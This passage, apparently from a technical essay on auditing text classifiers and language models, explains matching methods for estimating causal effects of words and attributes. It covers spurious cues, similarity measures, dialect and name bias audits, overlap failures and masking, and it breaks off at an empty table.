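| Sentences from film reviews (IMDB) | 10,662 | 90 | 174 | 0.776 |
| Sentences from Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 119 | 100 | 0.657 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 15,216 | 40 | 73 | 0.823 |
| Tweets, toxic or not | 6,774 | 72 | 45 | 0.686 |

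These results are moderate, but the task is hard because every word on the list correlates strongly with a label. Some spurious words appeared in 20 positive texts and only a few negative ones. The word classifier also worked when trained on one dataset and tested on the other for the same task, with AUCs from 0.699 to 0.744.

### What the quality of a match reveals

On the film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a coefficient of 1.3 in the word classifier, compared with 0.8 for the estimated effect. Words with close matches were more likely to be genuine. Comparing the coefficients is rough because some of the other inputs are variants of the same effect estimate and share its weight, but match quality was clearly very informative.

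Wang and Culotta don't explain in detail why it should. One reason may be that reviewers put opinions into stock phrases. Many adjectives fit into "it's … to see a movie that", so a sentence with "refreshing" in that position has many close matches. Names and topics tend to appear in less common phrasing. One positive sentence in their data is about the rise of hip-hop "culture", while in its closest match, hip-hop has a "history" and is a metaphor. The two sentences share a subject but make different claims, so we can't learn much about the effect of the word "culture" by comparing their labels.

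If that is right, match quality is evidence of what kind of word a cue is, but doesn't measure the cue's effect. A close match also makes the effect estimate more trustworthy, because less of the difference can come from the rest of the text. Poor matches are weaker evidence, because a genuine word may be too rare to have good ones. The researchers found that small samples caused many of their word classifier's errors. An auditor should report how similar the pairs were with any estimate, and treat a cue with only poor matches as untested.

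Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On texts where the spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence with "spielberg", removal raised the AUC by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for book reviews, and raised accuracy on toxic texts by up to 20% for comments and 30% for tweets. On sentences where the spurious word points to the right label, the AUC fell by about 20% for both sets of reviews. Overall performance on the film and book reviews gradually fell, because spurious words help more often than they mislead as long as new texts resemble the training data. These changes are also direct evidence, which the matched pairs could not provide, that the original classifiers had relied on the removed words.

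### Close matches with the opposite label

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, then used match quality alone to decide whether a word was genuine. For each word, they searched for the most similar context whose sentence had the opposite label. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977. They counted a word as genuine if its best match had a similarity above 0.95.

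Most of the words this rule picked out were genuine, but it missed many others. Human annotators judged 27 of its 32 words from the film reviews to be genuine, and 19 of its 23 from the book reviews. They had found 76 genuine words among the book review candidates, so the rule missed three quarters of them.

The researchers created new training examples by replacing each genuine word with an antonym and reversing the label, so that a negative sentence about "a free book that sounded boring" became a positive one about a free book that sounded interesting. The coefficient of "free", which had been −1.41 because the word was common in negative reviews, shrank to −0.919. Accuracy on book reviews that people had edited to reverse the label rose from 51.4% to 62.4%, while accuracy on the original reviews fell from 88.8% to 86.6%. For full-length film reviews, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.4%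 on the edited reviews but fell further on the originals, from 81.6% to 74.2%.

The rule can find examples, but it can't estimate an effect. King and Nielsen note that researchers who study matching uniformly advise against looking at the outcome while choosing matches, because people can then pick the result they prefer. This rule uses the outcome in its search, so the two labels in every pair differ by design, and averaging the differences wouldn't measure how often a word matters. The score also depends on a word's single best match, so frequent words have more chances to pass, and a common spurious word could pass because of one lucky pair.

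### Human labels and classifier outputs give different answers

Wang and Culotta, like Paul, compare labels that people gave to the texts, so they estimate a cue's effect on the correct label. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier responds to has to compare its outputs instead, as Gat and colleagues do.

The "spielberg" pair shows how much this can matter. On the film reviews, Wang and Culotta studied only words with coefficients of at least 1.0 or at most -1.0, so the coefficient of "spielberg", which their classifier treated as positive, must have been at least 1.0. Suppose it was exactly 1.0, and that "smoothly" has a coefficient of 0.5, "works" has 0.2 and every other word has 0. The classifier adds up the coefficients to get the log-odds of a positive label, then converts the log-odds into a probability. The table treats the fragments as complete texts.

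| Text | Human label | Log-odds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "it works under the direction of kevin" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| "smoothly under the direction of kevin" (edited) | None | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The matched pair gives a difference of 0 when the outcome is the human label, and 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 when it is the classifier's output. The name should not affect the output, but it does, so an auditor who relied on the labels would miss the classifier's bias.

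Conversely, if neither "refreshing" nor "rare" appeared in a classifier's training data, the classifier might ignore both words and give the two sentences in that pair the same output. The output difference would then be 0, while the label difference would still be 2.

The edited text in the last row changes only the name, which lowers the output from 0.82 to 0.62, so the cue "spielberg" accounts for 0.20 of the pair's difference. The other 0.07 is off-target, because "smoothly" raises the output more than "works" does.

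That edited text has no human label, so researchers who study labels need matching even for single words. Otherwise, they would have to pay people to label every new sentence. An auditor can query the classifier about the edited text, so for single words a direct swap is usually better than a matched pair. Matching is more useful for attributes such as tone, which an auditor can't change by swapping a word. For these attributes, the size of the off-target part depends on how the auditor decides that two texts are similar.

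## Deciding how similar two texts must be

Choosing a measure of similarity means deciding which features to hold fixed. Mozer and colleagues divide this decision into three parts: how to turn each text into numbers, how to compute the distance between two texts, and how large a distance to accept. They wanted to compare how Fox News and CNN cover the same story, so they counted two articles as similar if both were about the same event. An auditor who studies the effect of length might care more that two texts have the same tone.

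If the auditor has a causal graph, the two texts should agree on the confounders, and on the mediators only if the auditor wants the direct effect. It is easy to match on mediators by accident. One method that Toker and colleagues tested looks for a text that agrees with the original on every attribute except the target. In their graph of job applicants, this holds education and work experience fixed when the target is gender. The pairs therefore measure a direct effect, although the study compares the results with total effects.

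### What each measure holds fixed

The restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a classifier starts at 2.5 stars, adds 0.75 each for praise of the food and the service and 0.5 for praise of the ambiance, and subtracts the same amounts for complaints. It gives this review 3.0 stars and would give it 4.5 if the waiter were friendly, so the effect of good service is 1.5 stars. Suppose also that the collection contains only three reviews with good service. The one about pizza comes from Gat and colleagues, and the other two are made up.

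| Candidate | Main off-target difference | Output | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter." | Doesn't mention the decor | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Almost entirely different words | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| "Lovely decor and friendly waiter, but bland lobster." | Complains about the food | 3.0 | 0 |

Edit distance is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. By this measure, the short lobster review is closest, at three changes, compared with six for the bland lobster and eight for the pizza. Choosing the closest text this way preserves wording, length and style but doesn't take meaning into account, so replacing "lobster" with "crab" counts as much as replacing "rude" with "friendly". Toker and colleagues note that researchers often judge counterfactual texts by how many words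 they share with the original, although the definition doesn't require this. If a change in education also changes an applicant's work history, the correct counterfactual may share few words with the original.

General-purpose sentence embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity,

s(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Such a measure would probably pick the bland lobster, because that review mentions the same three things as the original and also combines praise with one complaint. It preserves the topic and the general sense, but the auditor has no say in how much each feature counts. According to Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, embeddings also register style, syntax and language. They don't always match human judgment better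 than simpler measures, either. When Mozer and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of news articles, cosine similarity between plain word counts tracked the ratings more closely than embeddings built with Word2Vec, a method from 2013.

If two texts count as similar when they match on a list of attributes, the closest match is the pizza review, which, like the original, praises the food and the ambiance and doesn't mention noise. This measure only ensures that the listed attributes stay the same. It gives exactly the right effect here because the imaginary classifier ignores everything that isn't on the list. A real one might react more strongly to "excellent" than to "great". Toker and colleagues trained a model to predict the attributes of each text, and its mistakes lead to bad matches.

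Another option is to compare the predicted probabilities of the attributes. Requiring equal attributes treats a review with a 51% probability of praising the ambiance the same as one with a 99% probability, but comparing probabilities can distinguish them. This method would probably pick the pizza review too. However, a middling probability can mean either that the praise is faint or that the predictor is uncertain.

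An encoder trained on the classification task (here, predicting the star rating) tends to keep what matters for the rating and drop the rest, such as which dish the customer ate. The closest match could easily be the bland lobster, because both reviews deserve 3.0 stars. The estimated effect would then be 0, because the bad food cancels out the good service. An embedding usually contains more information than the predicted rating, so the matching may not fail this completely. This kind of measure was the most accurate in Toker's study, but on Gat's restaurant reviews it did about as badly as picking matches at random.

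### An embedding trained on a causal graph

Gat and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each target attribute to find the matches that a causal graph requires. Their graph has four attributes: food, service, ambiance and noise. For every training review, they collected four sets of texts. The examples below are for changing the service from bad to good.

| Set | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
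| Counterfactuals | Rewrites in which ChatGPT changed only the service | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| Valid matches | Other reviews that agree on food, ambiance and noise | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Wrong edits | Rewrites in which ChatGPT changed a different attribute | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Wrong matches | Other reviews that disagree on food, ambiance or noise | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

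The table lists the sets in the intended order, from most to least similar to the original. The pizza review should rank above "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", even though the latter shares nearly all its words with the original. Wrong edits rank above wrong matches because they keep the original's style and sentence structure.

The training works as follows:

1. Train a small model to predict each of the four attributes, using reviews that people have labeled.
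2. Use its predictions to sort the other reviews into valid and wrong matches.
3. Have ChatGPT write up to ten counterfactuals per review, along with the wrong edits. Discard any counterfactual in which, according to the predictions, another attribute changed too.
4. Draw one text from each set for every review, and adjust the embedding to bring the similarities closer to the intended order. Go through all the reviews 15 times.

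The adjustment uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the review x is more similar to the texts in one set, P, than to those in another, N:

L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σₚ exp(s(x, p)/τ) / (Σₚ exp(s(x, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(x, n)/τ)) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. With τ = 0.1, a counterfactual at 0.9 and a valid match at 0.7 give a loss of 0.13. If the two similarities were the other way round, the loss would be 2.13. Four sets form six pairs, and training minimizes the sum of the six losses, each with the higher-ranking set as P. (The printed formula includes one pair twice and omits another, but the paper's description of its experiments implies all six.)

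The researchers also trained versions that left out one of the sets. This made almost no difference with an ordinary collection of reviews. But when they added wrong edits to the collection, versions trained without valid matches or without wrong edits often ranked the wrong edits above valid matches. The full procedure therefore seems most useful for collections that contain near-copies, such as form letters or CVs based on the same template.

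The embedding also depends on how ChatGPT rewrote the reviews to produce training examples. Nobody labeled the reviews for style or length, so the embedding learns to hold these fixed only to the extent that ChatGPT kept them the same. If ChatGPT corrected typos whenever it changed a review's description of the service, the embedding would learn to treat a text with typos and one without as a good match.

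### How close, how many and how much context

Whatever the measure, the auditor has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Wang and Culotta set a minimum of 0.95 for close matches with the opposite label, but that number can't simply be reused on other data, and it is hard to interpret even on theirs. "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long" scored 0.998, while "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" scored 0.977, even though the second pair differs in little more than the word under study.

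A safer way to set a threshold is to read pairs on either side of it. Mozer and colleagues had people rate the similarity of 505 pairs of articles, then trained a model to predict the ratings from 104 measures of distance. On 472 new pairs, its predictions correlated at about 0.94 with people's ratings. An auditor with a large collection could do the same and set the threshold on the predicted rating. The auditor would have to train the model on ratings of texts like those in the collection and give the raters clear instructions about which kind of similarity matters.

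Averaging over more matches helps only up to a point, because each further match is less similar to the original. For one of the classifiers Gat and colleagues studied, the error of their embedding was lowest at around 20 matches, and at 100 it was back to the level of a single match. These results cover only changes with more than 250 candidates, so fewer matches are probably better with a smaller collection. Toker and colleagues used three. More matches don't help if they all differ from the original in the same way, for example if every review with good service is also longer.

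For single words, the auditor must also choose how much of the surrounding text to compare. Close matches are easier to find for a short passage, such as the five words on each side that Wang and Culotta used, but words outside the passage can reverse its meaning. In "Nobody who sat through this long and expensive film found it refreshing", the five words before "refreshing" are "and expensive film found it". The measure would treat this sentence as if somebody had enjoyed the film. A wider context would include "Nobody", but fewer sentences would closely match it.

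### Texts without a good match

Some texts have no match above the threshold, and discarding them changes the population that the result describes. Short texts are easier to match. In Wang and Culotta's data, "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" had a perfect similarity of 1.00, since only "film" was left to compare. Suppose that half of the comments with an identity term are short and half long, and that the term adds 0.2 to the toxicity score of short comments and nothing to that of long ones. The average effect is then 0.1. If a strict threshold keeps 90% of the short comments and 10% of the long ones, nine in ten of the remaining comments are short, and the estimate is 0.18.

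A loose threshold keeps every comment but lets in more off-target differences. In the earlier toxicity example, civil matches for one in ten insulting comments made the estimate too high by 0.03. The same error here would give an estimate of 0.13, so the loose threshold does better. With more bad matches it would do worse, so an auditor should try several thresholds and see how much the estimate changes.

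In the comparison of Fox News and CNN, Mozer and colleagues tried 130 combinations of text representation and distance on 3,361 articles. Thirteen combinations found no pairs, and the others matched between 2% and 87% of the Fox News articles. The table shows three of the combinations, with quality on the raters' scale from 0 to 10.

| Method | Pairs | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Articles agree on 10 topics, each divided into two levels | 1,605 | 1.41 |
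| Articles agree on 30 topics, each divided into three levels | 50 | 5.69 |
| Cosine similarity of weighted word counts | 582 | 7.06 |

The topic methods found either many poor pairs or a few decent ones. Matching on word counts found better pairs than the strict topic method, and more than eleven times as many. When a threshold seems to force a choice between bad matches and very few matches, the auditor should try another similarity measure before accepting either.

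An auditor has alternatives to discarding a text that lacks a match. Toker and colleagues allow one attribute to differ if no candidate agrees on all of them. Wang and Culotta also compute an average that gives closer pairs more weight, which avoids a sharp cutoff but still shifts the result toward texts that are easy to match. An auditor can also have a language model rewrite the unmatched texts, but this introduces the model's own writing habits. None of these options fully makes up for a failure of overlap, where texts of a certain kind never occur with the target attribute. If the auditor does discard texts, the result should include a description of them, such as "mostly long comments".

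### When the measure registers the target attribute

A measure of similarity should ignore the target attribute, since the two texts are supposed to differ in it, but most measures include it. Suppose an auditor wants to compare a rude message with a polite one, on a politeness scale from 0 (rude) to 1 (fully polite). The squared distance between two messages is their difference in content plus the square of their difference in politeness. One candidate differs from the rude message by only 0.1 in content and is fully polite, so its squared distance is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Another differs by 0.4 in content and is half polite, so its squared distance is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. A search for the nearest message picks the second candidate, although its content is less similar and it differs half as much in politeness. The estimated effect of politeness will therefore tend to be too small.

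If all the candidates were equally polite, politeness would add the same amount to every distance and would not affect the choice. The problem is therefore worst for attributes that come in degrees, such as tone or length. It can also arise when the auditor compares predicted probabilities that include the probability of the target attribute. The search then favors texts in which that attribute is uncertain, so the auditor should leave that probability out.

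Fan and colleagues tried to remove unwanted attributes from embeddings. They had noticed that when one groups senators' tweets and summaries of bills by similarity, many groups consist mostly of tweets or mostly of summaries, whatever their subject. Their remedy uses LEACE, a method from 2023, which applies a linear transformation P to each embedding X. It chooses the P that minimizes

E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0,

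where C is the unwanted attribute. In words, it changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing every linear correlation with the attribute. In one multilingual test, the share of documents whose counterpart in the other language came first in a search rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

An auditor who searches only among texts with the other value of the target attribute should expect a smaller gain than Fan and colleagues found. They searched a collection that contained both languages, so a document in the same language as the query could rank above the right answer. The auditor's search already excludes the equivalent texts.

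Removing the target attribute can also damage the rest of the embedding. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation may distort the content if content and attribute are related, and auditors usually need matching because the two are related. In the toxicity example, insults are five times as common in comments with an identity term as in those without one. After LEACE removes identity terms, the two groups have the same average embedding, so the transformation has hidden part of the information about insults, the confounder that matching was supposed to hold fixed.

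It is hard to tell from the embeddings alone whether such a removal has worked. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash et al., 2026) compared LEACE with methods that need no labels for the unwanted attribute. One of these sorts the embeddings into clusters and removes whatever distinguishes the clusters. The paper tested it on summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. A linear model could then recover the source with an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.615 after LEACE with the true labels. Yet searches found a summary's counterpart among the first ten results almost as often, 78.7% of the time compared with 80.0% for LEACE. In some cases a nonlinear model could still recover the attribute after a linear one had nearly failed. A linear model's AUC therefore doesn't establish whether the matches will be good.

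A cruder solution is to leave words that convey the feature out of the comparison. In a study of media bias, Mozer and colleagues matched articles only on nouns and verbs. People had rated how much each article favored either party, and the researchers didn't want to match on the language that drove those ratings. An auditor studying tone could similarly omit adjectives and adverbs, although a verb like "slammed" would still convey tone.

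Gat and colleagues' training deals with the problem more directly. It moves each review's embedding closer to those of rewrites that differ from it in service, so the embedding becomes insensitive to service but still reflects food and ambiance. This is probably the best approach when a language model can make the change reliably. But then the auditor could also use the rewrites directly, unless they are too expensive or the model's rewriting patterns make them unsuitable.

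### The same message in two dialects

Dialect affects so many words at once that a search for similar texts is unlikely to find good pairs. One solution is to have people translate texts from one dialect into the other. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet describes bad dreams that "be feelin too real", which is translated as "feel too real".

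The researchers inserted each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective a is

(1/n) Σ log [p(a | tweet i) / p(a | translation i)],

where n is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English. They tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of June 2023. The adjectives with the highest scores included "ignorant", "lazy" and "rude". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. These results describe models that are now several generations old, so they can't tell us how strong the prejudice is today.

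The researchers repeated the experiments with unrelated tweets in the two dialects. People who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the translated pairs, which hold the topic fixed, isolate the effect of grammar and vocabulary but may understate the harm to real speakers, whom a model judges by everything they write. The unrelated tweets come closer to measuring that harm, but they don't isolate the effect of dialect, because a model may be reacting to the topics.

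The study found consistent results in the two settings and reports them together, but the settings also use different formulas. For the unrelated tweets, the researchers add up the probabilities for each dialect before taking the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose an adjective has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 in one pair and 0.10 and 0.20 in another. The formula for pairs gives 0, because the two ratios cancel. The formula for unrelated tweets gives log(0.12/0.21), or −0.56, because the second pair's larger probabilities dominate the sums. A difference between the settings could therefore come from the formula rather than the topics.

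Translation keeps a text's meaning but can change more than its dialect. All the originals are in African American English and all the translations are in standard English, so any habit of the translators appears only in the standard English texts. For instance, they may have tidied up the spelling by writing "because" for "cus".

Hofmann and colleagues looked for other explanations. They tested individual features of the dialect, such as "finna" for something about to happen, "ain't", and "be" for habitual actions. Each feature alone strengthened the association with stereotypes, though to very different degrees. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard English adequately explained the results. These findings make it unlikely that the translators' habits account for the whole effect. Also translating standard English tweets into African American English would show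 how much those habits contribute, for the same reason that rewriting a text in both directions does.

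## Confounding that remains after matching

A tweet and its translation are about as close a match as an auditor can get, but the translators' habits can still affect the comparison. The similarity measure may also miss an attribute that matters, or the only difference between two texts may signal several attributes. Some kinds of text may never occur with the target attribute, so they have no match. A measure detailed enough to capture every confounder may also capture the target attribute, and then no text with the attribute resembles one without it.

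### Attributes that the measure does not register

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) gives an example in which machine-generated texts that contain factual errors may also contain more inflammatory language than other texts. If an auditor matches texts on topic and length alone, the estimated effect of the errors will include some of the effect of the inflammatory language.

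Suppose 50% of the texts with errors are inflammatory, compared with 20% of their matches, and inflammatory language lowers a classifier's quality score by 2 points. The estimated effect of errors is then off by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. A larger collection would give the auditor closer matches on topic and length, but this reduces the bias only to the extent that topic and length predict inflammatory language.

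### First names and other bundled cues

A pair can also mislead when the two texts differ by only one word. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004, when they found that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Auditors now use it on language models. Any similarity measure would rate such a pair as nearly perfect, but as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes, a name rarely indicates only one attribute.

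Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the US about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, people assumed that someone with a typically black name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a typically white name. They ranked Hispanic names lower still. One of the five surveys also stated the person's education, and people still placed black names in a lower class than white ones, although the gap was much smaller if the person had a degree from an Ivy League university.

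This is hard to avoid by choosing names more carefully. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as black if highly educated black mothers often choose it (Jalen, Nia) than if less educated black mothers do (DaShawn, Tanisha). An auditor who replaces "DaShawn" with "Jalen" to raise the applicant's apparent class therefore also weakens the racial signal.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested the assumption that people respond only to the race a name suggests. They combined an audit that used many different names with public records about people who have those names. Crabtree's group cite the study as evidence that signals of social status do not influence the messages' recipients. The surveys could also be right, since people may infer class from a name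 without acting on it. The surveys show that class could affect an audit's results, but they don't establish that it affected any particular audit.

Language models draw similar inferences. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, gave models identical profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients under names that signal race and gender. When asked what the names conveyed, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social status they inferred varied with race. The researchers therefore describe their results as responses to all the signals in a name together. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, asked each model for the likely gender and ethnicity of every name in the study, and all the answers matched what the study intended. This kind of check confirms that a name carries the intended signal but can't rule out others.

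Names also vary in age and popularity. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested six models by having them fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and whiter. Gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and race. If an auditor's white names are also older and more common than the black ones, much of the apparent effect of race could come from age and popularity.

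This may be one reason audits of language models disagree, along with differences in models and prompts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one audit, of more than 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favored white women's names, and another in which black women's names got the least advantageous advice. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who planned 36 comparisons in advance and found none significant after correcting for multiple testing. Whether the model rated or ranked the applications made about as much difference as the names did. In the hiring decisions where Morla and colleagues found a consistent effect, white men's names scored lowest, though by less than a third of the ordinary variation between repeated calls.

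Names that signal class as well as race can create an apparent racial bias. Suppose a classifier ignores race but subtracts 2 points from a CV if the name suggests a working-class background. If 70% of the black names and 20% of the white names on the auditor's list suggest such a background, the black names score (0.7 − 0.2) × 2 = 1 point lower on average.

The auditor could add a line about social background to every CV. If the gap then disappears, the classifier was probably using names to guess class. If part of the gap remains, race is one explanation, but the classifier may also still be inferring class from names, as people in Crabtree's survey did even after learning about the person's education. Using many names per group, with similar ages and popularity, reduces the influence of age and popularity on the result. For gender, pronouns are a cleaner cue than names because they don't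 suggest a class or a generation.

Auditors don't always need to separate the signals. An employer may only want to know whether the system gives DaShawn a lower score than an otherwise identical applicant with another name, and swapping the names tests that directly. The combined signals become a problem when the auditor reports the result as an effect of race.

### Texts that have no counterpart

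Matching also requires overlap, which means that texts of every relevant kind occur both with and without the target attribute. If T = 1 for texts with the attribute and Z stands for the confounders, the condition is

0 < P(T = 1 | Z = z) < 1

for every value z that occurs. The probability in the middle is the propensity, which Paul estimated from the other words in a document. In practice, propensities very close to 0 or 1 are almost as bad as exact ones. If 99% of the texts of some kind have the attribute, a few unusual texts have to serve as matches for all the rest.

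Overlap can fail because a collection happens to lack certain texts or because those texts would make no sense. A company's email archive may contain no rude messages from its lawyers, though a lawyer could write one. Medical notes about a pregnancy almost never describe a man. In the first case, a language model can supply the missing texts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) does this even when one of the two groups is missing entirely, and acknowledges that the rewrites may change more than the intended attribute. In the second case, an auditor can still swap the patient's gender and query the classifier, but the result describes its behavior on notes it will hardly ever receive. It is usually better to leave such notes out of the average and report the omission.

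How much overlap the auditor needs depends on which texts the effect is averaged over. Estimating the average effect on texts that have the attribute requires each of them to have a possible counterpart without it, but texts without the attribute don't need counterparts with it. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes the effect on texts with the attribute less vulnerable to missing overlap than the effect on all texts.

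### The confounder trap

Overlap can also disappear because of how the auditor represents the texts. An auditor may choose an embedding that captures as much of each text as possible, to avoid missing a confounder, but such an embedding also captures the target attribute, which is part of the text. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) illustrates this with the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" The target attribute is sentiment, and the type of product is a confounder. An embedding of the full reviews places them far apart partly because of "loved" and "hated", which define the target attribute and are not confounders.

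They prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let b(x) be the representation of a text and e(x) = P(T = 1 | b(x)) the propensity that follows from it. The best possible guess about whether a text has the attribute is wrong with probability min(e(x), 1 − e(x)). Let R be the average of this over all texts, which is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach. For any margin α between 0 and 1/2,

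P(α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R/α.

Each text with a propensity between α and 1 − α contributes at least α to the average error, so if a share s of the texts lies in that range, R is at least α · s. Dividing by α gives the bound.

Suppose a predictor trained on the embeddings identifies the target attribute in new texts with an error of 2%. The lowest possible error R can't be higher than that, so at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of the texts have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. This limit is reached if 20% of the texts have a propensity of exactly 0.1 and the others have 0 or 1. With an error of 0.5%, the share is at most 5%. With an error of 10% or more, the bound is at least 100% and doesn't limit the share, so a high error doesn't prove that overlap is good.

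The toxicity example from the first section helps to interpret such a number. One comment in five contains an identity term, and insults are the only confounder. Identity terms appear in 56% of insulting comments and 12% of the others, so overlap is good. Predicting identity terms from insults alone would give an error rate of 18%, so an embedding that predicts them with 2% error must contain a lot of information besides the confounder. In a real audit, the error rate from the confounders alone is unknown. A very low error can therefore mean either that the embedding encodes the target attribute or that the confounders almost completely determine it.

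A search for similar texts does not reveal this, because it returns the nearest text without the attribute even if that text is far away. The nearest texts also tend to be ones that barely lack the attribute, like the half-polite message in the previous section, so the estimated effect is too small.

### Masking the words that define the attribute

As a remedy, Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the target attribute before computing the representation. The two reviews then become "I … this book!" and "I … this movie!", which still differ in product type but no longer in sentiment. This works if the masked text contains no information about the target attribute beyond what the confounders contain. Any propensity computed from the masked text is then an average of true propensities, so it can't fall outside their range.

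The first test used 1,000 simulated collections of documents, each a mixture of 20 topics. Two of the topics consisted of the words that define the attribute. The true effect was 0.5. The table shows results for a method that weights each document by the inverse of its propensity, so that documents unusual for their group count more.

| What the method adjusts for | Average error in the effect | Documents with a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
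|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.110 | – |
| Topics in the full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| The same topics after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics after deleting the defining words | 0.009 | 1.7% |

Adjusting for the full text was hardly better than not adjusting. LEACE restored overlap but gave the same error as no adjustment, because it removed the confounders along with the target attribute, a risk described in the previous section. A regression that predicted the outcome from the topics was less affected. Its error was only 0.019 with the full text, and masking reduced that to 0.009.

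Deleting words from a text destroys its grammar, so for language models the researchers replace them with mask tokens. But if texts with the attribute contain a defining word and the others don't, a model can identify the texts with the attribute from the mask token alone. The researchers therefore use the masked texts only to train a DistilBERT model, so that it can't learn to associate the defining words with the attribute, and then run the trained model on the original texts. Training also penalizes propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9, but this version of the method isn't guaranteed to preserve overlap.

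The method still did well on about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products. The target attribute was whether a review's sentiment words were all positive or all negative, and the researchers invented outcomes that also depended on the product category and how people used the product. For yes-or-no outcomes with weak confounding, the error fell from 0.151 without adjustment to 0.029 with masking. With strong confounding, it fell from 0.235 to 0.100, so more than 40% of the error remained. In each of the four settings, at least 87% of the reviews had propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

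The simulation may be too favorable to masking, because the researchers derived the confounders from the masked reviews, so hiding the sentiment words could not remove information about the confounders. In ordinary reviews, the same word often expresses both the target attribute and a confounder. For example, "delicious" is praise, but it also indicates that the product is food.

Masking also requires a list of the words that define the attribute. This list is easy to write for identity terms but not for politeness, which affects word order and what a writer leaves out. The unmasked text can also reveal the attribute. The overview in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that nine language models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés even after the identifying details had been removed. An auditor who matches texts by similarity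 can mask them first in the same way, but the evidence for masking comes from weighting and regression, not from matched pairs.

### Other ways to adjust for a text

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) keep only the information that predicts the outcome. They train a model to predict two outcomes for each text, one if it has the target attribute and one if it doesn't. Texts with the same two predictions count as comparable, even if they look different. This discards information that reveals the attribute but is irrelevant to the outcome, so the apparent lack of overlap may disappear.

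They tested this on 10,685 reviews of music products with simulated outcomes. With a true effect of 1, strong confounding and noisy outcomes, the new method's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.548 for a method that relies on the predicted outcomes alone. With no true effect, weak confounding and little noise, the new method did slightly worse (0.114 versus 0.076). Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, but those of the simpler method almost never did. In Neubrander and colleagues' simulation with Amazon reviews, the new method left only 2% to 6% of the texts with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. This can happen because the model that predicts the outcomes still receives the words that define the attribute as input.

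The choice of method can reverse a conclusion about real texts. Gui and Veitch studied whether polite complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau are more likely to get a timely response. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one, but after adjustment they were 20 points more likely. Neubrander's group studied hedging (phrases that express uncertainty) in complaints to the same agency. The unadjusted difference of −3.3 points shrank to −0.6 with masking, which is compatible with no effect. The true effect is unknown in both cases.

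A related problem arises when a text stands in for a confounder that nobody recorded. Researchers might use health records to adjust for how ill patients were before they took a drug. If the doctor wrote part of the record afterwards, that part may mention the drug or its results. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this "treatment leakage" and propose "text distillation", which removes the affected passages. They used GPT-2 to write documents in which some paragraphs depended on the treatment and others on the confounder, with a true treatment effect of 5.

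| Text used for adjustment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
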